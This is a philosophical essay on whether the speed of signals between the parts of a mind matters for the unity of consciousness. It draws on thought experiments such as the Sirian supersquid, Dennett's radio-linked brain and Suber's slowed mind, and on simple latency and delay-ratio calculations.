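# Does the speed of signals between the parts of a mind matter for the unity of consciousness?

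## What is being asked when we ask whether signal speed matters?

The unity of consciousness is the fact that the things a person experiences at one time usually come together in a single experience. Someone who looks at a book while their shoulder aches has one overall experience that includes both the sight and the ache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) recounts how Descartes used this fact to argue that the mind is not made of matter, because he could find no parts in his own mind and believed that everything material has parts. Kant was unconvinced, arguing that it would be no more mysterious for a system of components to achieve unified consciousness by acting together than for a thing without parts to achieve it.

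The question of whether signal speed matters assumes that minds have parts, which Descartes denied. The parts of a brain lie centimetres apart, and a change in one takes time to reach another. Would consciousness stay unified if the signals were much slower, or the parts much further apart? Could fast enough signals make one mind out of things that are now separate? Speed may also matter only through its effect on something else, such as how much information the parts exchange.

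### Experiences had together

"Unity" has several senses, and the question here is about phenomenal unity. *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) defines two conscious states as phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both at once. For example, when someone sees a book while feeling an ache, there is something it is like to see the book, something it is like to feel the ache, and something it is like to have both experiences together. This joint experience includes the other two. The two states need not concern the same object or make sense together.

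Bayne and Chalmers distinguish this from access unity, which two states have when a person can report and reason about both contents jointly. They illustrate the difference with a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for 250 milliseconds. When a tone afterwards indicated which row to report, people got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole grid, they got only 4.5 of the twelve. Bayne and Chalmers interpret this as a bottleneck in which each row was available for report, but not all three together. They allow that other interpretations are possible. On theirs, nothing suggests that seeing the grid was more than one experience, so a bottleneck can limit what someone can report at once without dividing the experience. Anyone who infers divided consciousness from divided reports has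 to address that possibility.

What makes two experiences unified? Bayne and Chalmers answer from the top down: a single larger state of consciousness takes in both. Bayne (2010), in *Phenomenal Unity*, spells this out in terms of parts and wholes, so that the sight of the book and the ache are unified because both are parts of one experience. Dainton (2008), in a chapter also called *Phenomenal Unity*, works from the bottom up. He considers and rejects the idea that experiences are unified by lying in one inner space, and the idea that a single act of awareness gathers them. In his view they stand in a basic relation of being experienced together, co-consciousness, which nothing more basic explains. (A minority, including Michael Tye, deny that a unified experience has smaller experiences in it at all.)

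Neither analysis mentions distance or time, so neither settles whether signal speed matters. But they differ over one pattern that delays might produce. In a long chain of brain-like parts, neighbours might exchange signals quickly and the two ends hardly at all. Experience A might then be had together with B, and B with C, but not A with C. The analysis that treats unity as a basic relation between pairs of experiences allows this unless one adds a rule against it. Bayne and Chalmers, who expect one total experience to include all the others, suspect that such a case is impossible and perhaps incoherent.

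We can also use unity to count conscious subjects. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) defines a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing outside the bundle. The paper acknowledges that this usage is unusual, and it does not equate subjects with bodies, persons or selves. One body could hold two subjects in this sense, and the two might even cooperate so well that everyone treated them as one person. This definition suits a question about signal speed because it leaves the answer open, whereas counting by bodies would decide in advance that whatever is in one skull is one subject and that a scattered thing is several.

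The drawback of defining a subject by unity is that "all of a subject's experiences are unified" becomes true by definition. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects more broadly that every plausible definition of "subject" has this effect. Bayne counts subjects differently, because he treats experiences as states of whole organisms and never of half a brain. So where one author finds two subjects in a body, another may find one subject with two separate sets of experiences, and they may disagree only about the word "subject".

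### Two processors and a cable

"The parts of a brain communicate quickly" could refer to the conduction delay between them, the bandwidth of their links, the processing speed of each part, or the synchrony of their activity. Network engineers already keep most of these apart. The University of Delaware's *Bandwidth and Latency*, a set of course notes, breaks down the time a message takes like this:

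latency = propagation + transmission + queueing

Propagation delay is the time a signal spends travelling, which equals distance divided by signal speed. Transmission delay is message size divided by bandwidth, and queueing delay is the time spent waiting in line. In this report, "conduction delay" means only propagation delay.

Suppose two processors are 10 centimetres apart, joined by a line that carries signals at 10 metres per second, which is very slow for a cable but reasonable for a nerve fibre. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross. The line carries 1,000 bits per second. Each processor performs 1,000 steps per second, and both emit a pulse at the same moment every 100 milliseconds.

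Coiling another 10 centimetres of line between the processors doubles the conduction delay to 20 milliseconds. The line still carries 1,000 bits per second, the processors work as fast as before, and their pulses still coincide because each processor runs on its own clock.

Adding nine more lines beside the short one raises bandwidth tenfold, but every bit still takes 10 milliseconds to cross. Long messages arrive complete much sooner, though. A 100-bit message takes 110 milliseconds over one line (10 for the crossing and 100 to feed the bits in) and 20 over ten. Transmission time, the time spent feeding the bits in, does not depend on distance, as O'Reilly's *High Performance Browser Networking* points out. A link can therefore have a long delay and high bandwidth, or a short delay and low bandwidth.

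If we replace each processor with one that performs 2,000 steps per second and keep the same line, we change the processing speed. If one processor's pulse comes 50 milliseconds late, so that the pulses alternate, the synchrony changes, which requires no change to the line or the processing speed.

Synchrony is the easiest of these to mistake for a short delay, but computers routinely synchronize their clocks over slow links. The IETF's *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2025) describes a scheme in which a client and a server record when each message leaves and arrives, and the client uses those times to calculate the network delay and the clock error separately. Suppose the client sends a request when its clock reads 0 milliseconds. The server's clock reads 15 when the request arrives and 16 when the reply leaves, and the client's clock reads 21 when the reply arrives. Subtracting the 1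 millisecond the server spent from the total of 21 leaves 20 milliseconds of network delay. If the two directions took equal time, the request arrived when the client's clock read 10, so the server's clock is 5 milliseconds ahead. The client can now correct its clock, although the link is as slow as before. Two processors could even stay synchronized with no link between them if both followed the same radio signal.

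The same distinction appears in work on consciousness. In *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, Sendall (2025) asks when a system's parts can still influence one another in both directions. He lists bandwidth, noise, delay and processing as separate reasons why an existing return path may be useless.

### The integration window and the delay ratio

Whether 10 milliseconds is a long delay depends on the system's integration window, the time within which events can combine into one experienced moment. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) puts this window at tens to hundreds of milliseconds in people, depending on the task.

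Experiments on perception have measured the time windows within which people combine stimuli. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, showed people a rapid stream of vertical lines, some of which had the lower half shifted slightly to one side. When one line was shifted, people named the direction correctly about 70% of the time, and the whole stream seemed to share the shift. When two lines close together in time were shifted in opposite directions, accuracy fell to 47%, which is chance, because the two shifts had merged or one had dominated. In earlier work with the same task, people could report both shifts once more than about 450 milliseconds separated them, and the window lasted roughly 290 to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person and the condition. Windows for combining sight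 with sound also last hundreds of milliseconds. They are narrower for simple flashes and beeps than for speech, and Zamfira, Di Dona and colleagues (2025), in *The rhythm of sensory input shapes audio‐visual temporal processing*, found that they shrink as the rhythm of the stimulus gets faster.

So a brain has no single time window. These figures also describe gaps between events in the outside world, and Menétrey and colleagues think the merging happens before anything becomes conscious. The figures are therefore probably only a rough guide to how long a brain has to combine its own activity.

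The delay ratio is the conduction delay divided by the integration window. It has no units. Bennett uses the same quantity, written as

x = D / (vθ)

where D is the distance across the system, v the signal speed and θ the window. If the two processors combine whatever reaches them within 100 milliseconds, their delay ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. When a theory also requires an answer to come back within the window, as Sendall's condition does, the ratio between two directly linked parts must be no more than one half.

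The ratio is informative only if something other than the delay fixes the window. If the window were defined as however long the parts need to finish their exchange, no delay would ever be too long. Bennett recognizes this problem and limits how long the window can be, because the states to be combined must last long enough to be combined. If the window is much longer, either those states end before they can be combined or what counts as a state changes.

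The question "what if the signals were slower?" can refer to very different changes, which we can distinguish using the ratio. The table applies three of them to the two processors.

| Change | Distance | Signal speed | Delay | Window | Delay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 cm | 10 m/s | 10 ms | 100 ms | 0.1 |
| Everything slows tenfold | 10 cm | 1 m/s | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 0.1 |
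| Only the link slows tenfold | 10 cm | 1 m/s | 100 ms | 100 ms | 1 |
| The parts move apart and the signals speed up | 2,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 10 ms | 100 ms | 0.1 |

When everything slows, the events inside the system keep their order and relative timing, so only an outside clock would show the difference. When only the link slows, a signal arrives just as the window closes, and the reply comes 100 milliseconds too late. The last row replaces the slow line with optical fibre, using the signal speed given in the Delaware notes. The processors can then be in different countries with the same delay they had on the desk. Philosophers' stories about bodies scattered in space and joined by light signals rely on the fact that faster signals can cover more distance in the same time.

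Speeding up the parts of a mind can have the same relative effect as slowing the link between them. If the window depends on how fast the processors work, making them ten times faster shrinks it from 100 milliseconds to 10. If the connection between them stays the same, the ratio of signal delay to window rises from 0.1 to 1.

If unity depended only on the delay ratio, slowing everything in a mind equally could not divide it, and neither could moving its parts farther apart while speeding up the signals to compensate. Someone who thinks either change would divide the mind has to identify another factor. This could be bandwidth, or a requirement that all the physical ingredients of an experience be present at the same instant.

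### Being conscious and being one

Suppose a system runs so slowly that one of its "moments" lasts a century. A person may doubt that there is any experience at all, or may grant the experience but doubt that it belongs to one subject. These are separate doubts, and the same fact about timing need not support both. Two people in conversation are conscious without being one subject, while a thermostat's parts work together well and hardly anyone concludes that it feels warm. Bennett's *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* offers a timing argument about whether an experience occurs. An argument that slow links would split a mind assumes that there is experience on both sides of the split.

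Schwitzgebel and Nelson also treat the two separately, as cases between zero subjects and one and cases between one and several. They doubt that the number of subjects must be a whole number in either kind of case. Their reasoning applies easily to delays. If the delay between two halves of a brain grew by a microsecond at a time, there might at some point be two subjects where there was one, but it would be strange if a particular microsecond made the difference. On their view, there could be a range of intermediate delays for which "one" and "two" are both wrong, or neither is definitely right.

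Two background assumptions affect what people expect from such cases. Materialism is the view that the physical facts, taken together, determine the mental facts. Functionalism is the view that what a state does in a system determines which mental state it is, whatever the system is made of.

A signal's travel time is a physical fact, so a materialist can hold either that it matters or that it doesn't. Sendall adds that the relevant facts may include more than the system's own parts. Two systems could have the same local states and internal organisation but differ in whether signals can travel both ways between their parts, because one system straddles the edge of a black hole. For a functionalist, delay matters only if it changes how the parts affect one another or the world. Slowing only the signals between the parts can easily change those effects, but moving the parts farther apart and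 speeding up the signals to compensate does not. Slowing the whole system equally is harder to classify, because it preserves the parts' effects on one another but disrupts the system's interactions with a world that hasn't slowed down.

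## Can a mind in separate pieces be one subject if its signals are fast enough?

The clearest example of a mind in pieces is the Sirian supersquid, an imaginary sea animal that Schwitzgebel (2014) describes in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. It lives on a planet orbiting Sirius and has a head and a thousand tentacles. Its head holds organs for digestion and reproduction, and most of its thinking happens in nodes spread through the tentacles. Supersquids are as intelligent as people, write philosophy about consciousness, and report having a single stream of experience.

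Supersquids' nerves are fine tubes that carry light, much like optical fibre. Later in their evolution, the limbs become detachable, with a transceiver on each side of the joint so that a detached limb can keep exchanging signals with the rest of the animal. The signals then shift to wavelengths that water degrades less, and the limbs start signalling directly to one another without going through the head. Eventually, a supersquid can send any number of limbs roving across the sea with "hardly any disruption" of its thinking.

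Schwitzgebel stipulates that a scattered squid is as integrated as a whole one and controls its limbs just as closely, so the limbs don't act alone and report back later. Limbs from several squids can mingle in the same water, and each animal's thoughts stay private because each uses its own wavelength. So a limb belongs to whichever mind it exchanges signals with, wherever it is. Schwitzgebel retells the story in *The Weirdness of the World* and concludes that some physically possible scattered beings could reasonably count as coherent entities with a unified stream of experience.

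### What the speed of light contributes

Parts of a mind can be much farther apart and still exchange signals in time if they use light instead of nerves. Suppose a supersquid's integration window is 100 milliseconds and a reply has to come back within it. With nerves that carry signals at 10 metres per second, two parts could be at most half a metre apart. Light in water travels at about 225,000 kilometres per second, so parts that signal with light could be roughly 11,000 kilometres apart, far enough to span most oceans.

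Schwitzgebel calls speed only "part of what enables" the squid's integration. Two ships flashing Morse code at each other also communicate at the speed of light, and nobody thinks their crews merge into one mind. The squid's limbs have to exchange a great deal of information, and that information has to directly affect what the other limbs are doing. Schwitzgebel says the fast nerves keep activity in the tentacles tightly synchronized, but slow nerves would probably disrupt recurrent exchange more than synchrony, since clocks can be synchronized over a slow link. One limb could no longer change what another was doing while the other was still doing it, and then feel the effects come back.

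Speed is also not a premise in the argument that the squid is conscious, which relies on how supersquids behave and how well integrated they are. Schwitzgebel accepts that a scattered animal with slow signals and equally sophisticated behaviour would have much the same claim to consciousness. Andy Clark had proposed that consciousness depends on high-bandwidth synchrony among neurons. Schwitzgebel replies that we would have no principled reason to deny experience to planet-sized aliens whose internal signals took hours to arrive. The light-carrying nerves make it believable that a scattered animal could hunt and hold a conversation at an ordinary pace, but they don't show that slower signals would divide it into separate subjects.

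### The case against scattered subjects

Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on assumptions about matter, aliens and the gaps between a mind's parts. He assumes materialism, and he thinks a materialist should accept that naturally evolved aliens who talk and act much as we do have experiences, whatever is inside them, because refusing would be chauvinism about Earth. If supersquids are physically possible, a general theory of consciousness has to cover them even if none exists.

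A remaining objection is that a thing in pieces isn't really one thing. Someone's left shoe, the Eiffel Tower and the rings of Saturn don't ordinarily count as a single object, but the squid's limbs differ because they work together as one integrated system. Schwitzgebel calls the prejudice against scattered things "contiguism", by analogy with racism and sexism, and suggests that it may be built into our visual system.

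Some philosophers think the suspicion is more than prejudice. David Barnett starts from what he calls the Datum, that a pair of people cannot itself have an experience, though each person can. Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, examines competing explanations of this. Barnett's is that conscious beings must be simple, meaning that they have no parts. This would exclude brains as well as supersquids, and Mills notes that it would overturn almost every materialist account of what we are. Madden (2015), in *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject*, proposes instead that our everyday conception of a subject requires it to be topologically integrated, or roughly, all in one piece, which would count against supersquids but not brains.

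Madden may be right about the everyday conception, but people formed it by dealing with animals that come in one piece. A defender of supersquids can also accept a third explanation of the Datum, which is that pairs of people have no experiences because they are poorly connected. Speech carries very little of what goes on in one brain to the other. Every pair of people anyone has met is both separated by a gap and poorly connected, so our confidence that pairs have no experiences doesn't show which of these facts matters. The supersquid is useful for considering the gaps on their own, because its separate parts are well connected.

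A better objection is that the squid might contain many subjects. Its behaviour is good evidence that there is experience in it somewhere, but a thousand subjects who cooperated perfectly might also say "I" and claim to have a single stream of experience. For unity, Schwitzgebel relies on the squid's reports and on the stipulation that its thinking is fully integrated, and a sceptic could reject both. But the same sceptic would have to worry about the two halves of an ordinary human brain, whose owner also says "I", so the doubt isn't specific to minds in separate pieces.

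### Brains joined by radio

Philosophers imagined replacing nerves with radio long before the supersquid example. In *Where Am I?*, Dennett (1978) tells a comic story about himself, in which surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. They reconnect each severed nerve with a pair of radio transceivers, one on the brain and one on the nerve stump in his skull. The surgeons tell him to think of this as "a mere stretching of the nerves", since moving his brain an inch inside his skull wouldn't harm his mind. His body then travels to Tulsa while his brain stays in Houston, and he decides that he is in two places at once.

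Dennett mentions signal delay, writing that light is "fast, but finite" and that he can hardly track a moving object with his eyes when his brain and body are more than a few miles apart. The real delays would be too short to cause this, since radio covers 8 kilometres in about 27 microseconds and the roughly 700 kilometres from Houston to Tulsa in a little over 2 milliseconds. A longer delay would spoil this sort of coordination, but Dennett never suggests that it would split his experience. His brain stays whole throughout, and the gap lies between brain and body. When the radio links fail one after another, he goes deaf, loses his voice and goes blind, and then finds himself in Houston without a body, still thinking. The story gives much more support to the idea that a person can be scattered than to the idea that the physical basis of a single experience can be.

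At the end of the story, engineers have built a computer copy of Dennett's brain, called Hubert, and they feed it the same inputs as the brain. At first their outputs match so closely that Dennett can switch control of his body from one to the other in the middle of a sentence without noticing. Then a slight difference appears and grows, and whichever one is not in control spends two weeks experiencing what the body does without being able to control it. Like two processors that follow the same radio signal, the brain and the copy were synchronized but not connected to each other, so nothing corrected the difference when it was still small.

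Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines the reverse of a supersquid. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last question. He disconnects the two halves of his brain at will, works on one approach with each, and then reconnects them. The halves stay in place, but for a while he has two separate streams of thought. If that is possible, physical closeness is not enough to unify a mind. Parfit was extrapolating from real split-brain patients, and he recalls in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that their cases drew him into philosophy. Schwitzgebel credits Parfit as one inspiration for having the supersquids begin to swap limbs, which has loosened their ideas about where one individual ends and another begins.

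Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) is the story that comes closest to addressing signal speed. Scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After a drunken watchman splits the brain into its two hemispheres, they plan to join the halves with wires, one for each broken connection. Cassander, a worrier, asks whether a whole-brain experience might require the halves to be physically close. The others dismiss his concern on the grounds that the brain could not register the difference.

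An objection about time does stop them. Only the link would slow. Signals would take slightly longer to cross the wires than to cross an intact brain, while everything inside each hemisphere ran at its usual rate, so the overall pattern of firing would be garbled. Someone suggests radio, believing that it takes no time, and the others correct him. The scientists worry about the changed pattern, and have no separate worry that delay would split the experience in two. The delay would be small compared with the timing of real neurons, at least for the radio signal itself, which crosses 10 kilometres in about 33 microseconds, whereas a nerve impulse lasts around a millisecond.

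They solve this by replacing the signals with a device on each hemisphere that plays back the impulses that hemisphere would have received from the other, with exactly the right timing. This removes the delay, but neither half now affects the other. If that is acceptable, the halves needn't run on the same day. Ten centuries later, every neuron sits in its own bath with its own attendant. One attendant realises that if position, causal connection and relative timing don't matter, a single firing of one neuron of each type would be enough for every possible experience. Ordinary heads already contain those firings. The belief that experience depends on brains is then self-defeating, unless Cassander was right about at least one of his conditions.

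Zuboff does not say which condition must be kept. A supersquid fails only the condition that the parts be close together. Its limbs still affect one another, in the right order and at nearly the right time. Someone who requires causal connection can therefore accept that the squid is one subject and deny that the playback devices are. Requiring closeness as well would also avoid the absurd conclusion, but that requirement needs a separate argument, because the absurdity appears only after the other conditions have been dropped.

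### An orbiting computer and 200 robots

In all these stories, the connections are either as good as the originals or missing. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) consider intermediate cases in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*. They borrow from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* to imagine a computer called Aleph orbiting a planet, in constant satellite contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that a computer can be conscious and that functional and informational processes are what matter. Readers who think consciousness requires a brain can imagine that the robots have modified organic brains.

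If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send back camera and microphone feeds, there is presumably one mind. If the 200 robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are presumably 200. The interesting cases have substantial processing at both ends. Schwitzgebel and Nelson count 201 minds when the signals carry little content and the receiver has to do a lot of work on them before they affect its opinions or behaviour. They count one when the signals are "swift and thick" and go straight to the centres for thought and movement, so that it hardly matters whether processing happens in a robot or in Aleph.

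The middle cases are easier to picture with an example. Twenty robots examine a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen initially represent it as 50% blue and four as 70%. Aleph might adopt the majority figure, or it might average them:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

It sends the result back, and the four dissenters might drop their own figure or settle on a compromise. Action can work similarly. One robot's local plan is to pick Flower 1, with strength 3.4, and Aleph's plan for that robot is to pick Flower 2, with strength 2.6. The robot follows the stronger plan, wherever it came from. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask the reader to resist describing this as either a conversation between minds or one mind making a decision.

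They also say that gaps of space, "crossed without meaningful delay due to the speed of light", are irrelevant to counting persons as they mean it, but they assume this rather than argue for it. The assumption leaves open what a meaningful delay would do, and their two main cases don't settle it. The single mind has fast, rich and direct signals, while the 201 minds have thin and indirect ones, so speed never varies alone. The comparison doesn't include a link that is rich and direct but slow.

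Whether Aleph's delay matters depends on its orbit. From an altitude of 600 kilometres, a direct signal takes 2 milliseconds to reach a robot below. From 36,000 kilometres, where communications satellites often sit, it takes 120 milliseconds, and a reply arrives after 240. If the window is 100 milliseconds, the delay ratio is 0.02 in the lower orbit and 1.2 in the higher one, although the link may carry as much information per second in both.

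On Schwitzgebel and Nelson's approach, a 240-millisecond delay should matter indirectly. A robot reaching for a flower that sways in the wind can't wait that long for Aleph's plan, so it would always act on its local plan, and where the processing happened would no longer be arbitrary. Deciding which field to harvest next week could still draw on the whole system. The higher orbit might therefore leave the system well integrated for slow decisions but poorly integrated for fast ones, which wouldn't obviously make it either one mind or 201.

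### From gradual connection to an uncertain number

Suppose someone joins two separate conscious brains one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who take this example from Luke Roelofs, argue in their 2025 paper that there are only four possibilities: the number of subjects stays the same throughout, there are never any subjects, the number changes abruptly at some connection, or it changes without a sharp boundary. A radical panpsychist, who thinks every collection of things has its own experience, can accept the first, and someone who denies that conscious subjects exist can accept the second. Everyone else has to choose between an abrupt change and one without a sharp boundary.

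Schwitzgebel and Nelson think an abrupt change is implausible because each added connection changes how the system works so little. The change would also have to be perfectly sharp for every pair of subjects and every way of joining them, so one blurred case would refute the claim that it is always abrupt.

If the change between one subject and two is blurred, the number of subjects might be indeterminate, neither definitely one nor definitely two, or it might be a definite fractional amount, such as 1.34. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that at least one of these is possible, and they admit that it isn't obvious what would make something exactly 0.8 of a subject. They think that describing a system between one mind and 201 as "101" minds would mislead, because it suggests something like 101 ordinary people. A map of which experiences are unified, and how strongly, might be more accurate,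 much as one can describe a complicated cloudscape precisely without counting clouds.

The number of subjects has practical consequences. If robot A3 makes a promise, the promise could be A3's or the whole system's. If A3 walks into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, that could be a suicide ordered by someone else, or something more like a person sacrificing a limb.

The argument assumes that connection is what makes a mind one, and that connection comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) consider three ways to resist its conclusion.

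### Counting by bodies

One could count bodies, which gives 201 however the robots are connected. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that this is wrong because they are interested in persons as thinking things, but the method deserves more consideration. Bodies are publicly observable, so people can agree on how many there are without a theory of consciousness. Bodies also last, whereas the quality of a radio link can change from minute to minute. And Bayne treats experiences as states of whole organisms, which implies something like this method.

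Counting subjects by counting bodies gives strange results for supersquids. If every separate piece counts as a body, a squid that releases 300 limbs to go hunting becomes 301 subjects, then one again when they return, even though its thinking hasn't changed. If the scattered squid still counts as one body because its parts work together, then integration determines the number of subjects after all. The method also doesn't guarantee a whole number, since it can be unclear how many bodies there are. Counting bodies doesn't tell us which experiences are had together, though it may be the right way to count organisms.

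### Sudden transitions

Gradual causes can have sudden effects. For example, a beam bends a little further with each added weight until it snaps. As a mind's integration gradually increases, it might likewise switch suddenly from a 201-person pattern to a one-person pattern at some threshold.

Signal delay offers a good example of how this could happen, because feedback loops have real thresholds. Suppose Aleph keeps correcting the position of a robot's arm. Let x be the error at time t, k the strength of the correction, and τ the time between an error and the arrival of its correction. In the simplest textbook model, the error changes at the rate

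dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The arm settles if k × τ is less than π/2. Above that value, corrections arrive so late that they increase the error, and the arm swings more and more widely. If k is 10 per second, the critical delay is about 157 milliseconds. Aleph could therefore steady the arm from the low orbit but not from the high one, where the round trip takes 240 milliseconds. From there, the robots would have to control their own arms, which would change how the whole system works.

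So delay can produce a qualitative change at a particular value, though the change is less abrupt than it looks. The swings die away at 156 milliseconds and grow at 158, but so slowly that several seconds of behaviour would look much the same at either delay. Schwitzgebel and Nelson similarly point out that ordinary phase transitions have intermediate states when examined closely. They also see no reason why every system should have a threshold, or why the threshold should fall exactly where one subject becomes many. The robots' loop for moving an arm might fail at one delay and their loop for agreeing about flowers at a much longer one.

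### Subjecthood as all-or-nothing

The last way to resist is to accept that the physical changes are smooth but insist that the number of subjects is still sharp. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this view Discrete Phenomenal Realism. Many people find it natural because it seems that someone either feels the ache together with the sight of the book or doesn't, and a halfway state is hard to imagine. If every experience belongs to exactly one group of experiences felt together, the number of groups is always a whole number.

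Another argument that unity can't be vague doesn't rely on imagination. If nothing is vague at the most basic level of reality, and being experienced together is a basic relation, as Dainton holds, then it can't be vague whether two experiences are unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge this in their 2025 paper. One can avoid the conclusion by denying that unity is basic, as they think Dennett would have done. The argument also allows unity to come in precise degrees, because a basic quantity such as mass can vary smoothly without being vague.

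Defenders of partial unity reply that a halfway case is hard to imagine because the attempt is contradictory. Anyone who tries to imagine two partly unified experiences brings them together in a single act of imagination, which unifies them fully. Similarly, no one expects to be able to imagine the taste of one person's tea and the sound of another person's piano as one experience. This reply works as a defence because it explains why we would fail to imagine partial unity even if it existed, but it gives no positive reason to think that it does.

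Their more aggressive reply changes the robot example. Most of the thinking of robots A1 and A2 now happens in a box that hovers between them, connected to both as tightly as the parts of an ordinary mind are connected to each other. Each robot also does a little processing itself. The box produces experiences that seem to belong to both robots, while each robot has one experience that the other lacks. A defender of sharp counting can say that two minds share the very same experiences in the box. Each robot's private experience is then unified with the shared ones but not with the other robot's private experience. Or the defender can say that each experience in the box occurs twice, although the same process would produce it only once if the box were attached to a single robot.

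They then add a switch that turns off private experiences. Suppose that 200 robots share 999,999 experiences, and that each robot also has one private experience, such as a faint shape at the edge of its visual field. If turning off the private experiences reduces the number of minds from 200 to one, someone could create and remove 199 minds by flicking the switch back and forth. If the number stays at 200, there are 200 minds with nothing in their experience to tell them apart. Neither result is contradictory, but both are awkward for someone who chose sharp counting because it seemed obvious.

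If delay matters to unity and the boundary is sharp, there would also be an exact distance at which the experiences of a supersquid's roving limb stopped being part of the whole. A believer in sharp counting can avoid this by denying that delay affects unity, but then has to find another physical difference to mark the boundary.

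## Would a mind still be one if everything in it ran slowly?

Aleph's higher orbit caused trouble because the robots kept working at their usual pace while its signals were on the way. Suppose instead that a mind's signals, the parts that exchange them, and its integration window all slow by the same factor. For example, two parts of a brain might have a conduction delay of 20 milliseconds between them and an integration window of 100 milliseconds. The receiving part needs 10 milliseconds to respond, and the link carries 1,000 bits per second. The table shows the effect of slowing all of this a thousandfold.

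| Quantity | Normal speed | A thousand times slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduction delay | 20 ms | 20 s |
| Integration window | 100 ms | 100 s |
| Delay ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Time until a reply arrives | 50 ms | 50 s |
| Bandwidth | 1,000 bits per second | 1 bit per second |
| Bits sent per window | 100 | 100 |

As with the earlier tenfold slowdown, the delay ratio doesn't change and events inside the system keep their order. A reply still arrives halfway through the window, so each part is still affected by the results of what it sent while it can use them. Bandwidth falls to one bit per second, but the parts exchange as much information per window as before. States that overlapped for 30 milliseconds now overlap for 30 seconds, so even someone who thinks all the ingredients of an experience must be present at one instant has no new reason to deny that the mind is unified.

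If everything in a system slows by the same factor, the longest delay it can tolerate grows by that factor. Aleph could steady a robot's arm only if the strength of the correction times its delay stayed below π/2. With a strength of 10 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the product is 1, so the arm settles. If the arm and its controller both slow a thousandfold, the strength falls to 0.01 per second and the delay rises to 100 seconds, so the product is still 1. The arm follows the same path but takes a thousand times as long to settle.

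All of this assumes that the window slows too, as it would if it depended on how long the brain's own states last.

### Pails, marbles and a knob

In *Mind and Baud Rate*, Suber (1989) asks whether a mind could survive this kind of slowing. "Baud rate" here means the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. Suber imagines replacing the brain's neurons with pails, and its signals with marbles that someone carries between pails on foot. The pails could be light years apart, and at 5 kilometres per hour a marble would take more than 200 million years to cross one light year.

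Marbles and pails might leave out something essential about brains, so Suber also imagines keeping the brain and slowing its electricity and chemistry with a knob. The mind might stop abruptly at a certain speed, or it might fade gradually. If there is a cut-off, it could be the same speed for every mind, or it could depend on something physical in the system, such as the distance between its parts.

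The engine and bulb analogies both describe a mind losing consciousness, not one mind becoming two. Slowness would divide a mind only if it weakened the connections between the parts more than the parts themselves, and slowing everything equally doesn't normally do that. Uniform slowing threatens unity mainly because it might end experience altogether.

Suber argues that a mind would still be one if everything in it ran slowly. We don't notice the tiny delays between one neuron's firing and the next, and perhaps we couldn't, because the mind that would have to notice them consists of those firings. In the same way, a fingertip can't feel the empty space inside its own atoms. If the delays are unnoticeable in principle, they should be unnoticeable at any length. In a note added in 2000, Suber infers that slowing everything down would leave the mind "just as sharp, only slower".

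But a mind that the knob had switched off wouldn't notice anything either. Suber runs into this problem with an intelligent machine that someone repeatedly turns off and on for longer and longer periods. Asking the machine whether it noticed the gaps may be like expecting to experience death. So the argument gives a good reason to think a slow mind wouldn't feel jerky to itself, but it doesn't show that a slow brain would be conscious at all.

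### A program or a balloon?

Suber compares the mind with two other things that arise from many small events. A program does the same work on a slow processor as on a fast one, but a balloon shrinks if cooling slows the air molecules inside it. Slowing the mind would therefore do no harm if consciousness is like the program, but would make the mind fade if it is like the balloon.

The program comparison is natural for anyone who thinks running the right program is enough for experience. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, describes how much slowness this view would allow. A computer's clock could tick once every thousand years without changing the computation. The machine's parts could even be scattered for 999 of those years, as long as someone reassembled it for each tick. A moment of experience might then take billions of years. Maudlin finds this "exceedingly odd" but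 can't see how to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

Maudlin says that slowness gives no good reason to reject the computational theory of consciousness, then spends the rest of his paper arguing that the theory is false for a reason unrelated to speed. His claim is more limited than the conclusion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* credits to him, which is that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. He therefore gives little support for the possibility of slow minds to anyone who isn't already a computationalist.

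Maudlin's scattered computer is also a much more extreme case than Suber's knob. In a uniformly slowed brain, signals are always travelling and each part is always changing, if very gradually. While the computer is in pieces, no part of it affects any other. This makes no difference to its program, which specifies the order of states but not how long each one lasts. The comparison is weak here because programmers chose to leave duration out of the description, and it takes a further argument to show that experience can do without it too.

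Suber asks whether an intelligent program would still be intelligent on a disk in a drawer, where it isn't running at all. One can say no and still accept that a mind remains a mind however slowly it runs. Slowing a system by any finite factor leaves its parts affecting one another in the same order, whereas in a stopped system no signal ever arrives. Dennett (1987) points out in *Fast Thinking* that a program on the shelf can't even add 2 and 2.

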